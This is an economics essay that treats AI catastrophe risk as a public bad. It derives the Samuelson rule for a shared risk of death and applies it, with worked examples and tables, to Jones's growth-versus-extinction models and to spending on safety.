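# The Samuelson rule for AI catastrophe risk as a public bad

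## Why catastrophe risk counts as a public bad

The Samuelson rule is a result in public economics, the study of taxation and government spending. It gives the efficient amount of a good that many people enjoy at once, such as national defence, or of a harm that many people suffer at once, such as dirty air. The American economist Paul Samuelson derived it in 1954 with public services in mind, but it also applies to catastrophe risk, the probability that advanced AI causes a disaster that kills everyone in the group under consideration. When that group is all of humanity, the disaster is extinction. Many AI researchers take this danger seriously. Under the rule, catastrophe risk should rise only until the extra output from a little more risk equals the total compensation that the people who bear it would need.

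The reason to accept any such risk is economic growth. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) uses a simple model of this choice. AI raises consumption growth to perhaps 10% a year, compared with the 2% that the United States has averaged for 150 years, but each year of use carries perhaps a 1% chance of human extinction. Society decides how long to run the AI. Jones admits that the risk figures are "completely made up", but the argument depends on the growth and the danger coming from the same activity. Safety research may weaken that link, and Jones grants that it could be wise to wait for it, but society still faces the choice as long as some risk remains.

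### What a risk of death is worth

Economists usually judge a gamble of this kind by its expected utility: multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. Let u(c) stand for the utility that a person gets from consumption c, and p for the probability of catastrophe. Jones sets the utility of death to zero, which leaves

EU = (1 − p) · u(c)

Jones can set the utility of death to zero because a utility scale has no natural zero. u(c) must then be above zero for anyone who would rather live than die, so the level of utility matters here, unlike in a choice between apples and pears. For example, suppose u(c) = 6 + ln c, with c in multiples of today's consumption. Utility today is 6, and doubling consumption raises it to about 6.69. Doubled consumption with a 5% risk of death is worth accepting, because its expected utility is about 0.95 × 6.69 = 6.36, which is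 more than 6. It is no longer worth accepting if the risk is above about 10.4%.

For small changes in risk, a more convenient measure is a person's marginal rate of substitution (MRS), the extra consumption they would need to accept a small increase in risk, divided by the size of that increase. In the notation above, it equals u(c) / [(1 − p) · u′(c)], where u′(c) is marginal utility, the extra utility from one more unit of consumption. Someone who would need at least $5,000 to accept an extra 0.1 percentage points of risk has an MRS of $5,000 / 0.001, or $5 million. A lower MRS means a higher tolerance for risk.

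The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the marginal rate of substitution (MRS) between money and a person's own probability of death. US agencies use figures of around $10 million. At that rate, a person would pay about $1,000 to lower their chance of dying by 1 in 10,000. If 10,000 people did so, they would spend $10 million in total and could expect one fewer death among them, which is where the name comes from. The figure does not imply that a person would accept $10 million for certain death. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to an average American, more than a year's GDP per person. The amount can exceed a year's income because the VSL covers all the years a person has left.

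Growth comes as a percentage of consumption, so Jones also expresses the value of life as a multiple of consumption. The value of a year of life is

v = u(c) / [u′(c) · c]

Spreading $10 million over the 40 years that a 40-year-old might still live gives $250,000 per year, about six times the $40,000 that Jones takes as average US consumption, so v ≈ 6. (The 2025 paper uses $56,000 for consumption, which would lower v to about 4.5, so 6 is a rough estimate.) A year of life can be worth more than everything a person consumes in it because u′(c) · c counts every dollar of consumption at the value of the last one, while u(c) also includes the extra value of earlier dollars, such as the ones that bought food.

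### One level of risk for everybody

Nothing so far requires people to share the risk. A driver who pays $1,000 extra for a car that lowers their own risk of death by 1 in 10,000 gets the benefit, as do any passengers. The neighbour can keep an older car and spend the money on a holiday. Each ends up with the level of risk they prefer at the price, without needing the other's agreement.

Now suppose that $1,000 would buy a reduction of 1 in 10,000 in catastrophe risk. All 340 million Americans would benefit, and with a VSL of $10 million the reduction would be worth $340 billion in the United States alone. Only $1,000 of that would go to the person who paid, so a purely self-interested buyer would refuse at a price of $1,001. No buyer could have a different level of risk from their neighbours at any price.

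Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a comment on Jones's 2025 paper, emphasizes this difference. Jones benchmarks spending on AI risk against the value of a statistical life and American spending on Covid-19. But car safety, airplane safety and Covid measures mostly protect the people who pay for them. People who stayed at home during the pandemic reduced their own risk more than anyone else's, and a government that invested in vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. A country that spends money on preventing extinction protects every other country as well.

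The textbook terms for this are rivalry and excludability. A good is rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others, as with bread, and excludable if its owner can keep others from using it. Both definitions carry over to harms. A tonne of rubbish is a rival harm because a tonne in one town's dump is not in another's. A harm is non-rival if one person suffering it does not spare anyone else, and non-excludable if people cannot escape it individually. A public bad is both non-rival and non-excludable. A 1% chance of extinction fits this definition well. Each of some eight billion people faces that 1% chance, and each would still face it if there were twice as many people.

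Economists took a long time to separate the two properties. The Swedish economists Knut Wicksell (in 1896) and Erik Lindahl (in 1919) treated taxes as payments for public services, with each person paying according to how much they valued them. Samuelson's two-and-a-half-page paper of 1954 gave the mathematical conditions for an efficient amount of a public good. A year later, in *Diagrammatic Exposition of a Theory of Public Expenditure*, Samuelson presented the argument in diagrams and credited the theory to Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers of the previous 75 years. Pickhardt (2006), in *Fifty Years after Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure"*, notes that economists conventionally date the modern theory from the 1954 paper but still disagree about its fundamentals and about how far it can guide government spending.

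Exclusion came into the theory mainly through the public finance economist Richard Musgrave. Desmarais-Tremblay, in *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*, traces the idea to a 1939 footnote in which Musgrave pointed out that one contributor among many can pay less without visibly affecting the service. If all contributors reason this way, funding shrinks, a problem economists now call free riding. By 1941 Musgrave was explaining the problem by the impossibility of excluding people who don't pay, and in a 1969 paper he became the first to define public goods by both non-rivalry and non-excludability.

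Samuelson thought non-rivalry was more basic than non-excludability. A toll could be charged on an uncrowded road, but it would keep away drivers whose trips harm nobody. Musgrave eventually agreed. Both properties matter for catastrophe risk. Because the risk is non-rival, its total harm is the sum of the harm to each person, and because it is non-excludable, no market will form in which people buy the amount of protection they want.

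People who face the same risk can value reducing it differently. James Buchanan (1968), in *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, notes that a public service can be equally available to two people who place quite different values on a little more of it. With catastrophe risk the differences could be very large. Under the utility function from the example above, v = 6 + ln c, a person who consumes half the US average has a v of 5.3, and one who consumes twice the average has a v of 6.7. A year of life is then worth about $106,000 to the first and $535,000 to the second. If extra consumption loses its value faster, as in another of Jones's cases where v = 7c − 1, the figures are $50,000 and about $1 million. Jones concludes that people on low incomes would be more willing to gamble on AI, and that rich people and very risk-averse people would be less willing. They all face the same p, so most of them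 will find it either too high or too low.

### Hard cases

The classification is cleanest when the disaster kills everybody with certainty and nobody can prepare for it. Real dangers may be messier.

A bunker that gives its occupants an even chance of surviving the disaster is a private good, because it has a limited number of places and a door that locks. Musgrave made a similar point in 1959 with a circus, where the audience watches the show together but the owner can still charge for entry. The bunker leaves the catastrophe risk outside the same for everyone but reduces the harm to its owner. With a VSL of $10 million, a one-point rise in catastrophe risk costs $100,000 to a person with no place in a bunker. It costs a person with a place more than $50,000, rather than exactly half, because life after the disaster would presumably be worse. A perfect bunker would take its owner out of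 the affected group. It is doubtful how much this matters for AI. A bunker might help against an engineered virus, which is one of the dangers Jones mentions, but it is hard to see how it would help against a hostile superintelligence. If shelters did work, the first buyers would probably be rich people, whose MRS in dollars is the highest, so the sum of everyone's MRS would fall by more than the number of places suggests.

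A disaster that strikes a single country is a public bad for the people who live there, so only their valuations should be added up. But nobody may know beforehand which country it will strike. Chevalier draws a parallel with asteroids. An asteroid large enough to wreck civilisation arrives with a probability of about 1 in 700,000 a year, and everyone shares that risk. One large enough to destroy a city, or to cause mass casualties in some region, arrives with a probability of about 1 in 20,000 a year, and astronomers may not be able to tell where it will land until very late. Since the United States covers 2% of the earth's surface, Chevalier counts 2% of that probability as an American risk. The total for the United States is 2.4 in a million per year, of which roughly 1.4 is common to humanity and 1.0 is the country's share of the local danger. Chevalier considers local AI disasters "completely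 plausible" too, so AI risk may divide in much the same way, with a different group of people exposed to each part. The public bad analysis applies to both parts, but only the part common to humanity requires adding up valuations across the whole world.

Catastrophe risk can count as a public bad even when people have unequal odds of survival. Buchanan gives the example of a fire station that is closer to A's house than to B's. If fire protection is measured by the probability that a house burns, A gets more of it than B, and hardly any public service reaches people equally. Buchanan instead measures the service at the source. The same fire station is available to both, and B values it less because it gives B's house less protection. Catastrophe risk can be treated the same way. Let p be the probability of the disaster, and let each person have their own probability of dying if it happens.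 With a VSL of $10 million, a person who would die with probability 0.9 would need $90,000 in compensation to accept a one-percentage-point rise in p, and a person who would die with probability 0.5 would need $50,000. These amounts can be added because both value the same change in p.

Buchanan describes two complications that also apply to AI risk. First, an observer can't easily tell whether a person has a low valuation because they do not mind the danger or because less of it reaches them. Second, the town can choose where to build, which affects who is endangered. If developers can likewise choose between kinds of AI that endanger different people, a single number p no longer describes the decision, and an efficient plan has to specify the mix of dangers as well as their amount.

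In the last case, the gains from AI are shared unequally. In Jones's model everybody's consumption grows at the same rate, but AI profits are ordinary income, as rival and excludable as any other. The risk is still a public bad, just as factory smoke is no matter who owns the factory. But when the gains are unequal, an increase in risk can pass the test of efficiency and still make many people worse off. Suppose that AI adds 0.1 percentage points to catastrophe risk and raises income by $30,000 for each person in half the population, and by nothing for the other half. With a VSL of $10 million, the added risk is equivalent to a loss of $10,000 per person. The average gain of $15,000 exceeds this loss, so the winners could compensate the others and still come out ahead. Without compensation, each person in the other half is worse off by the equivalent of $10,000.

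### The level of risk and the knowledge that lowers it

Writers on AI and public goods more often describe "AI safety" as a public good than catastrophe risk as a public bad. The two are close, since less of a public bad is a public good. But "AI safety" also refers to a body of techniques, and a company that discovers a reliable way to control its models can patent it, license it or keep it secret. Such knowledge is non-rival but excludable, which makes it a club good, like an academic journal behind a paywall. The reduction in catastrophe risk from using it, however, is non-excludable. The company can sell the technique to other developers, who will pay for the benefits to their own business and safety, but it cannot charge the billions of other people who are also made safer.

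Wulfsohn (2016), *Friendly AI as a global public good*, is an early statement of the idea, written for the research project AI Impacts. It divides the subject in a similar way, using the economist Scott Barrett's classification of global public goods. Solving the technical problem of control is a "single best effort" good, like deflecting an asteroid, because one success is enough for everybody. A single rich country may find it worth paying for alone. Keeping countries from seizing the benefits of superintelligence for themselves is a "mutual restraint" good, like the non-use of nuclear weapons, because every country has to hold back. Wulfsohn expects that a race between countries would put speed ahead of safety and so undermine the technical effort as well. The essay assumes that governments lead the development of AI, which was not true in 2016 and is not true now. Its "friendly AI" also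 includes a fair spread of the benefits, not only the absence of catastrophe. Since a few people could capture those benefits, friendly AI is a less pure public good than a low p.

The fullest examination of the label so far is *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and other institutions. They accept that companies bear the costs of safety measures and cannot capture most of the benefits, so markets will probably supply too little, and that states have a similar reason to leave the expense to others. They also accept that protection against a global danger reaches people everywhere, whoever paid for it. They doubt the label partly because producing this protection takes computing power, research money and skilled people, which are rival and excludable.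 Firms can also withhold testing methods as trade secrets, and states may withhold them to stay ahead of other states. The public statements they compare name different goods. Scientists who met in Venice in September 2024 meant safety protocols and verification, and other declarations that year referred to scientific knowledge or the capacity to govern AI.

One of their objections bears on the case for sharing knowledge. Some safety work makes AI more capable, and some of it requires very capable AI to begin with, which Blomquist and colleagues call the "safety-capability paradox". For example, a tool that shows how a model reaches its answers can help an overseer but also help a rival build a stronger model. Samuelson argued against tolls on an empty road on the assumption that one more driver makes nobody worse off. That assumption fails if one more user of a safety technique may also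 become a more dangerous developer, so some secrecy could be efficient. Blomquist and colleagues therefore look for safety work that can be separated from capabilities, such as procedures for reporting incidents, and for trusted intermediaries who could pass on the rest.

Blomquist and colleagues also worry about fairness. Poorer countries may see safety requirements as holding back their development, as they did with emissions limits. Talk of a common good can also lead to the same duties for every country, even though only a few created the problem. Private companies might invest less in safety research if everyone expected them to give the results away.

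Critics' most serious doubt about calling AI safety a "global public good" is about accountability. If all of humanity should help to provide safety, the few companies and governments that build the most powerful systems may find it easier to pass the responsibility around. This is a fair criticism of the phrase, but it has less force against the idea of a public bad, which can harm everyone and still come from a few identifiable sources. An economist can add up the harm that factory smoke does to everyone downwind without asking them to share the blame.

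## Deriving the rule for a shared risk of death

A level of risk is efficient if no other level, combined with any division of the resulting output, would make someone better off and nobody worse off. To find such a level for two people, economists hold one person's expected utility fixed and maximize the other's. *Public Goods and Private Goods*, a lecture by the economist Theodore Bergstrom, applies this method to two flatmates, Cecil and Dorothy, who divide a joint income between rent and private spending. Both use the whole flat, so its size is a public good for them. They should rent more space as long as the amounts of private spending that each would give up for another square foot add up to more than its rent. For a shared risk of death, the signs are reversed, because people need extra consumption to accept more risk, and that consumption has to come from the output that the risk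 makes possible.

### Two people and one risk

Call the two people Ana (1) and Ben (2). Both die with probability p. If they survive, they have an output of Y(p) to divide between them, and Y rises with p because riskier AI is more productive. The problem is to choose p, c₁ and c₂ so as to

maximise (1 − p) · u₁(c₁)

subject to (1 − p) · u₂(c₂) ≥ U and c₁ + c₂ ≤ Y(p)

where U is any expected utility that Ben could have. The standard tool is a Lagrangian, a function that adds each constraint to the goal with a multiplier in front. Here λ goes with Ben's utility and μ with output:

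L = (1 − p)u₁(c₁) + λ[(1 − p)u₂(c₂) − U] + μ[Y(p) − c₁ − c₂]

At the best point, a small change in any of the three choices leaves L the same. Setting the three derivatives to zero gives

for c₁: (1 − p)u₁′(c₁) = μ

for c₂: λ(1 − p)u₂′(c₂) = μ

for p: u₁(c₁) + λu₂(c₂) = μY′(p)

Now divide the equation for p by μ. In Ana's term, replace μ with (1 − p)u₁′. In Ben's term, replace it with λ(1 − p)u₂′, so that λ cancels. The result is

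u₁ / [(1 − p)u₁′] + u₂ / [(1 − p)u₂′] = Y′(p)

The left side is Ana's MRS plus Ben's. The right side is the marginal rate of transformation (MRT), the extra output per unit of added risk. This equation is the Samuelson rule for a public bad, and each further person adds a term on the left.

An example shows why the two sides have to match. Suppose Ana's MRS is $5 million and Ben's is $15 million. To accept another 0.1 percentage points of risk, Ana needs $5,000 and Ben needs $15,000. If the added risk brings $30,000 of output, that is enough to compensate them both with $10,000 left over, so the old level of risk was too low. If it brings only $12,000, they should reduce the risk instead. Cutting it by 0.1 points would cost them $12,000 of output, and together they would give up about $20,000 for it. They can gain by changing the risk unless the extra output is exactly $20,000.

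Ana and Ben can spend compensation only if they survive, so 1 − p appears in the denominators. The higher the existing risk, the less promised money is worth to them and the more of it they need. Economists call this the dead-anyway effect.

The MRT depends on what society gives up. In the lecture notes *Public Goods*, it comes from moving workers from a private good to a public one. If a worker can make either four units of the private good or two units of the public good, each unit of the public good requires giving up two units of the private one. With AI, society gives up growth when it chooses a lower risk.

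### How private risks differ

Suppose instead that Ana and Ben each choose their own risk, as workers do when they choose between a dangerous job and a safe one. Ana's risk is p₁, Ben's is p₂, and output depends on the total danger they take on, Y(p₁ + p₂). There are now two derivatives for risk, one for each person, and the same steps lead to

MRS₁ = Y′ and MRS₂ = Y′

Y′ works like a market price, so the workers' MRSs don't need to be added up. An employer who pays workers the value of what their risk produces will pay everyone the same premium per unit of risk. Each worker takes on risk until their MRS rises to that premium. Ana minds risk less than Ben, so she takes on more of it, but they end up with the same MRS.

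*The Foundations of Welfare Economics* (Hicks 1939) gives the general condition for private goods, which is that the MRS between any two commodities must be the same for everyone who consumes both. Otherwise people could gain by trading. If Ana needed $5,000 to accept another 0.1 points of risk at work and Ben needed $15,000, Ben could pay Ana $10,000 to take over some of his dangerous work, and both would be better off. Such trades leave people with different amounts of risk but the same MRS. Ben cannot transfer his share of a catastrophe risk to Ana, so they bear the same amount and their MRSs remain different.

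### Paying for safety with taxes

Treich and Yang (2021), in *Public Safety under Imperfect Taxation*, apply Samuelson's rule to government programmes that save lives, such as flood protection. In their model there are H people, and person i survives with probability pᵢ(G), where G is what the government spends on safety. (Their p is a probability of survival, the opposite of the p above.) A planner chooses G and a tax for each person so as to maximise the sum of expected utilities. The taxes are lump sums, which do not vary with how much a person works and so do not discourage work. The planner's choice satisfies two conditions:

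pᵢ(G) · uᵢ′ = μ for every person i

Σ pᵢ′(G) · uᵢ = μ

Dividing the condition for G by μ, and using the condition for taxes to replace μ in each person's term, gives

Σ pᵢ′(G) · VSLᵢ = 1, where VSLᵢ = uᵢ / [pᵢ(G) · uᵢ′]

Here pᵢ′(G) is the increase in person i's chance of survival from one more dollar of spending, and multiplying it by the VSL gives its value in dollars. The 1 on the right is the dollar spent. The government should therefore spend on safety until the last dollar buys survival gains worth a total of one dollar to all the people it protects.

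For most programmes, the calculation requires knowing who gets the protection. Treich and Yang show that the average VSL is enough only if people's safety gains are uncorrelated with their VSLs. This isn't a problem for a catastrophe that kills everyone, because cutting its probability raises everyone's chance of survival by practically the same amount. The marginal benefit of spending is then p′(G) times the sum of all VSLs. Since a cut of 1 in 10,000 is worth $340 billion to Americans, the last billion dollars spent on safety should lower the risk by about 1 in 3.4 million. If another billion would lower it by more than that, the government is spending too little.

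Treich and Yang's planner gives everyone's utility the same weight, so it taxes the rich more heavily until an extra dollar has the same expected value to everybody. The equation also holds with unequal weights. If the planner cared twice as much about Ana as about Ben, the weight of two would appear in both conditions and cancel, just as λ did in the two-person problem. The equation does require a government that can set a separate lump-sum tax for each person, and most of Treich and Yang's paper is about what changes when the government cannot.

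### Paying for safety with growth

To apply the rule to AI, we need to know how much output a little more risk brings. Jones's model supplies this. Using AI for T years multiplies consumption by exp(gT), where g is the growth rate, and leaves a probability of survival of exp(−δT), where δ is the risk per year. To keep the problem simple, Jones has all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, after which the survivors consume a constant amount forever. With N identical people and a discount rate of ρ on future utility, expected welfare is

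exp(−δT) · (N/ρ) · u(c₀ · exp(gT))

One more year of AI lowers each person's expected utility in proportion to δ · u(c), because they may die, and raises it in proportion to g · c · u′(c), because they consume more if they live. AI use should stop when the two are equal, which happens when v = g/δ. Jones calls g/δ the "A.I. Benefit-Cost" ratio.

Jones derives this condition for identical people only. A version for people who differ in both consumption and v follows from putting the same growth and survival functions into Samuelson's rule. Assume that everyone's consumption grows at the rate g. Catastrophe risk after T years is p = 1 − exp(−δT), so another year raises it by δ(1 − p). Total output is Y = Σcᵢ, and another year raises it by gY. Dividing one by the other gives

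MRT = gY / [δ(1 − p)]

Person i's MRS is uᵢ / [(1 − p)uᵢ′], which is the same as vᵢcᵢ / (1 − p). When the sum of these equals the MRT, 1 − p cancels and leaves

Σvᵢcᵢ / Σcᵢ = g/δ

The left side is the mean of v, weighted by consumption. AI use should continue as long as this mean is below g/δ and stop when it reaches that value. If everyone is alike, the mean is v, and the condition is the same as Jones's.

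Compensation in this formula is a permanent rise in yearly consumption, not a single payment. With a v of 6 and consumption of $40,000, a person needs 6 × $40,000 × 1% = $2,400 more per year to accept an extra 1% risk. Over 40 years that comes to $96,000, close to the $100,000 that a VSL of $10 million implies.

The Samuelson rule adds up the harm to everyone, but N drops out because AI raises the consumption of each person it endangers. Twice as many people need twice as much compensation, but they also receive twice as much extra output. Spending on safety is different because the same dollar lowers catastrophe risk for everyone, however large the population. In this framework, a larger population therefore justifies more spending on safety but not a shorter period of AI use.

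### An example with three people

Dina, Emil and Flora make up a small society. They consume $20,000, $40,000 and $140,000 a year, and their values of v are 3, 6 and 10. AI raises all incomes by 10% a year. The table shows, in thousands of dollars a year, what one more year of AI would bring each person and how much compensation each would need for the risk, treating a year as a small step.

| | Consumption | v | Extra income | Compensation needed at δ = 1.25% | Compensation needed at δ = 1% |
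|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | 20 | 3 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| Emil | 40 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2.4 |
| Flora | 140 | 10 | 14 | 17.5 | 14 |
| Total | 200 | 8.5 (weighted mean) | 20 | 21.25 | 17 |

At a risk of 1.25% a year, the three would need $21,250 in compensation, but the AI would bring only $20,000. It should stop, even though Dina would gain $1,250 from another year and Emil $1,000, and together they would outvote Flora, who would lose the equivalent of $3,500. Flora could pay the other two their combined gain of $2,250 a year to give up the AI and still be better off than if it ran.

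At a risk of 1% a year, they need only $17,000, so the AI should run. The cutoff risk is g/8.5, or about 1.18% a year.

How long it should run depends on how v changes as people get richer. Suppose each person's utility is the logarithm of consumption plus a constant that differs from person to person. Then v equals utility, and 10% growth raises everyone's v by 0.1 a year. The weights stay the same because all incomes grow in proportion, so at δ = 1% the weighted mean rises from 8.5 to the required 10 in 15 years. By then everyone's consumption is about 4.5 times what it was, and the total risk is 1 − exp(−0.15), or 13.9%.

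None of the three would choose the efficient period of 15 years. Flora, whose v is already 10, would want to stop the AI at once. Emil would want 40 years, as Jones's identical people do with log utility, and Dina would want 70. A majority vote would choose Emil's 40 years, with a total risk of 33%. The efficient period is much shorter because Flora has 70% of the consumption and so 70% of the weight. With an unweighted mean of v, which starts at 6.3, the AI would run for about 37 years. The weights come from measuring both compensation and output in dollars, not from a view that Flora's life matters more, but they have the same effect on the answer as such a view would.

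### What "efficient" means

After 15 years of AI, Flora consumes $627,000 a year if the world survives, but her expected utility has fallen from 10 to 9.9. She would need another $79,000 a year to be as well off as she was at the start. Dina now consumes $90,000 a year and could give up $57,000 of it without being worse off than at the start. Emil consumes $179,000 and could give up $74,000. Together they could give up $131,000, which would cover Flora's loss with $52,000 left over.

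They may not actually pay her. Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939 that a change is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, stresses that the payment is "a theoretical possibility, not a fact". Kaldor's example was Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which made bread cheaper and landowners poorer. Kaldor wrote that an economist could show that consumers gained enough to compensate the landowners, but that whether the landowners should be compensated was a political question.

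Hicks stopped there because adding up utilities would be like taking a temperature with many thermometers that all work on different principles. The economist would have to decide how much weight to give each reading, and economics provides no basis for that decision. A test based on possible compensation needs no such weights. But as Treich and Yang point out, a project can pass this test and still fail to increase social welfare if the wrong people pay.

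Payment would also change the efficient level of risk. If Dina and Emil compensated Flora in full, splitting the bill in proportion to their incomes, the person with the highest v would have a larger share of consumption, so the weighted mean would reach 10 after about 12 years instead of 15. Both outcomes are efficient, but the 15-year outcome leaves Flora worse off than at the start, while the 12-year outcome leaves nobody worse off. Once AI has been used for 15 years, no change in the length of use, with or without payments, could help Flora without hurting Dina or Emil.

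The efficient amount of a public good or bad generally depends on how people divide their other resources. In an example from Bergstrom's *Allocation and Distribution* (1998), two people should spend between half and two-thirds of their joint resources on a public good, depending on how they divide the rest. If they divide it equally, they should spend three-fifths. Samuelson was aware of this. According to Hammond, in *The Economist as Social Physician*, Samuelson's 1954 paper used a "social welfare function", a ranking of outcomes based on ethical views, to select the best of the many efficient outcomes. Samuelson did not think it was an economist's job to choose that function.

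The compensation test also has a logical flaw. Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that a change and its reversal can both pass the test if the change increases the total amount of one good and reduces that of another. AI use does this, since it brings more output and less safety. The problem does not arise over a small step, because prices and valuations hardly change, so it is safer to apply the test one step at a time than to several decades of change at once.

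### When the condition is not enough

Small changes do no good at the point derived above, but this could be true of a minimum as well as a maximum. Bergstrom proves in a lecture that the Samuelson condition is sufficient for efficiency if people have ordinary convex preferences, everyone has some private consumption, and each unit of the public good costs the same. Bergstrom adds that most of the results also hold if the cost rises with each unit.

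AI in Jones's model does not fit either case, because growth compounds. An extra year of growth adds more output when the economy is already rich, so the MRT increases with risk. The compensation that people need also increases. The condition identifies the best stopping point only if compensation rises from below the MRT to above it at that point, which for identical people means that v must rise with consumption.

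Whether v rises with consumption depends on γ, the percentage by which marginal utility falls when consumption rises by 1%. Log utility has a γ of 1. Jones shows that v rises with consumption if γ is 1 or more, and Jones, like most macroeconomists, concentrates on those cases. If γ is below 1, the rule can fail. For example, if γ = ½, u(c) = 4 + 2√c and today's consumption is 1, then v = 2 + 4/√c, which is 6 today and falls as people get richer. With g = 10% and δ = 2%, the condition v = 5 holds after just under six years. That is the worst time to stop, because expected utility has fallen from 6 to its minimum of 5.94. It passes 6 again after about eleven and a half years and keeps rising without limit, even as the chance of survival approaches zero. It is hard to believe that anyone has such preferences.

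When people differ, the weighted mean of v can fall even while each person's v is rising. Suppose Dina, Emil and Flora again have log utility and face a risk of 1.25% a year, but all the extra output goes to Dina. The AI fails the test at the start by the same $1,250 as before. If it runs anyway, Dina's share of consumption grows, and because Dina has the lowest v, the weighted mean falls. After about 16 months, Dina consumes $49,000, the weighted mean is 8, and the condition holds exactly. From then on, more AI passes the test. Someone who stopped the AI simply because the condition held would therefore stop it just as it was becoming worthwhile.

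Hicks listed two further sets of requirements for this reason. "Stability conditions" ensure that the point is a maximum, not a minimum. "Total conditions" ensure that people could not do better by giving up some activity altogether, and these matter a good deal for AI. Suppose Dina, Emil and Flora face the original example's risk of 1% a year, plus a one-off risk of 1% from switching the AI on at all. The one-off risk lowers the chance of survival by the same proportion whether the AI then runs for one year or thirty, so it cancels out of the condition, which still gives 15 years. But Dina and Emil can no longer afford to compensate Flora, however long the AI runs, so by the compensation test the three should leave it off.

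The best amount of AI use can also be zero without any one-off risk. If the weighted mean of v starts above g/δ and would only rise from there, the condition never holds, and every year of AI makes matters worse. The rule then becomes an inequality, with the sum of everyone's MRS greater than the MRT at zero use. For Dina, Emil and Flora, this happens whenever the risk exceeds 1.18% a year and their incomes grow in proportion. For a society of people like Emil, with a v of 6, the limit is 1.67%.

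Equality can also fail at an efficient point because somebody has nothing left to trade. In an example from Bergstrom's lecture, two people have three units of resources between them and value a public good equally. The Samuelson condition is met at one unit of the good. If one person owns all the resources, that person will buy only a quarter of a unit. The sum of their MRSs is then twice the cost, yet the outcome is efficient because the other person has no private consumption to offer in exchange for more. Very poor people are close to this second person's position with catastrophe risk. They could receive compensation for a higher risk, but they have almost nothing to pay with for a lower one.

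## What growth models say about the efficient level of risk

Economists have quantified the tradeoff between growth and catastrophe risk mainly in models where everyone is identical. In these models, the efficient level of risk doesn't depend on population size. It is the level each person would choose if they could decide for everybody, so nobody has to compensate anyone else. This level depends on how much a typical person values their life and how much they would gain from being richer.

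### How fast extra consumption loses its value

In Jones's simple model, AI use should stop when v reaches g/δ, which is 10 if growth is 10% a year and the risk is 1% a year. How long v takes to rise from 6 to 10 depends on γ, which economists also call risk aversion.

| γ | Years of AI use | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
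| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the risk is 2% a year instead, the AI should be used only if v is no higher than 5. Since v is already 6, the AI should stay off in all three cases.

The gap between 33% and 4% arises because utility has a ceiling when γ is above 1. With γ = 2 and today's consumption set to 1, utility is u(c) = 7 − 1/c. It is 6 today, 6.5 if consumption doubles and 6.9 if consumption rises tenfold, but it never reaches 7. A person with this utility function would refuse a risk of death above 1 in 7 even in exchange for unlimited wealth. Log utility has no ceiling, so enough consumption can make up for any risk short of certain death, an implication Jones finds unappealing.

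All three utility functions have the same v today, so they imply the same VSL for an average American, and the $10 million figure isn't evidence for any one of them over the others. But they imply different VSLs for people with higher incomes. A person who consumes twice the average should have a VSL about 2.2 times the average with log utility, and 4.3 times with γ = 2. Good data on how the VSL varies with income would therefore be more useful for estimating the efficient level of risk than a better estimate of the average VSL.

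Jones's remark that poor people would gamble more on AI than rich or cautious people can also be expressed as the number of years of AI each person would want. With γ = 2 and a risk of 1% a year, a person who consumes half the average would want about 11 years, with a total risk of 11%. A person with average consumption would want 4.5 years, and a person who consumes twice the average would want none. Caution matters about as much as income. Among people with average consumption, the preferred period ranges from 2.4 years with γ = 3 to 40 years with log utility (γ = 1).

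### Longer lives

Jones's second model considers that AI might also cure diseases. In it, society either adopts AI permanently or never does. Adoption raises growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a single, immediate risk of extinction. The cutoff is the highest risk at which adoption is still worthwhile. With γ = 2, the cutoff is 4.9% if AI only makes people richer. It rises to 29% if AI also halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With γ = 3, the same reduction in mortality raises the cutoff from 1.9% to 26.5%.

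Faster growth makes much less difference to the cutoff. With γ = 2 and no increase in lifespan, the cutoff would be only 7.1% even if AI made consumption infinite overnight. The utility from consumption is bounded, but each extra year of life adds as much utility as the one before. Jones describes lower mortality as "in the same units" as extinction risk.

Most of the 29% comes from the lower death rate. Discounting and the chance of dying each reduce the weight of future utility by 1% a year, so a life at constant utility is worth 1/0.02 = 50 years of present utility. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67 years. A person should accept up to a 25% risk of immediate death for this gain alone, since three-quarters of 67 is about 50. Higher consumption accounts for the remaining percentage points, about four.

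The result depends on what would happen to medicine without AI. Jones assumes the death rate would stay at 1% if society rejected AI. If ordinary research would halve it anyway, the longer lives would not count as a benefit of AI, and the cutoff with γ = 2 would be about 4%. If rejecting AI only delayed medical progress, the cutoff would fall somewhere between these cases. Jones also assumes that AI would double life expectancy, to show how much longevity could matter.

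Giving more weight to the future widens the gap between the cutoffs with and without longer lives. For an AI that makes consumption infinite, with γ = 2, Jones lowers the discount rate by about 1.5 percentage points. Without longer lives, the cutoff falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction destroys a more valuable future. With longer lives, it rises from 30% to 91%. The rise comes partly from population growth, since births continue at the same rate while fewer people die. In a simpler example with no discounting and a fixed number of births each year, the cutoff for an AI that doubles everyone's lifespan is 50%.

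### Spending to lower the risk

Jones's 2025 paper takes the development of AI as given and asks how much to spend on making it safer. The answer is a product of three factors:

s / (1 − s) = η · δ · V

Here s is the share of GDP that goes to safety, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The risk δ is now a total for the coming decade or so, not a yearly rate. V is the value of a person's remaining life as a multiple of their consumption. The formula is another form of the Samuelson rule for safety spending. As a rough lower bound, Jones multiplies an η of 0.01, a δ of 1% and a V of 180 to get 1.8% of GDP.

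The full model's baseline assumes a 1% probability of extinction after ten years if nobody spends anything to prevent it. Spending can eliminate at most half of this risk, and spending one year's entire GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. With γ = 2 and no value placed on future generations, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP each year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

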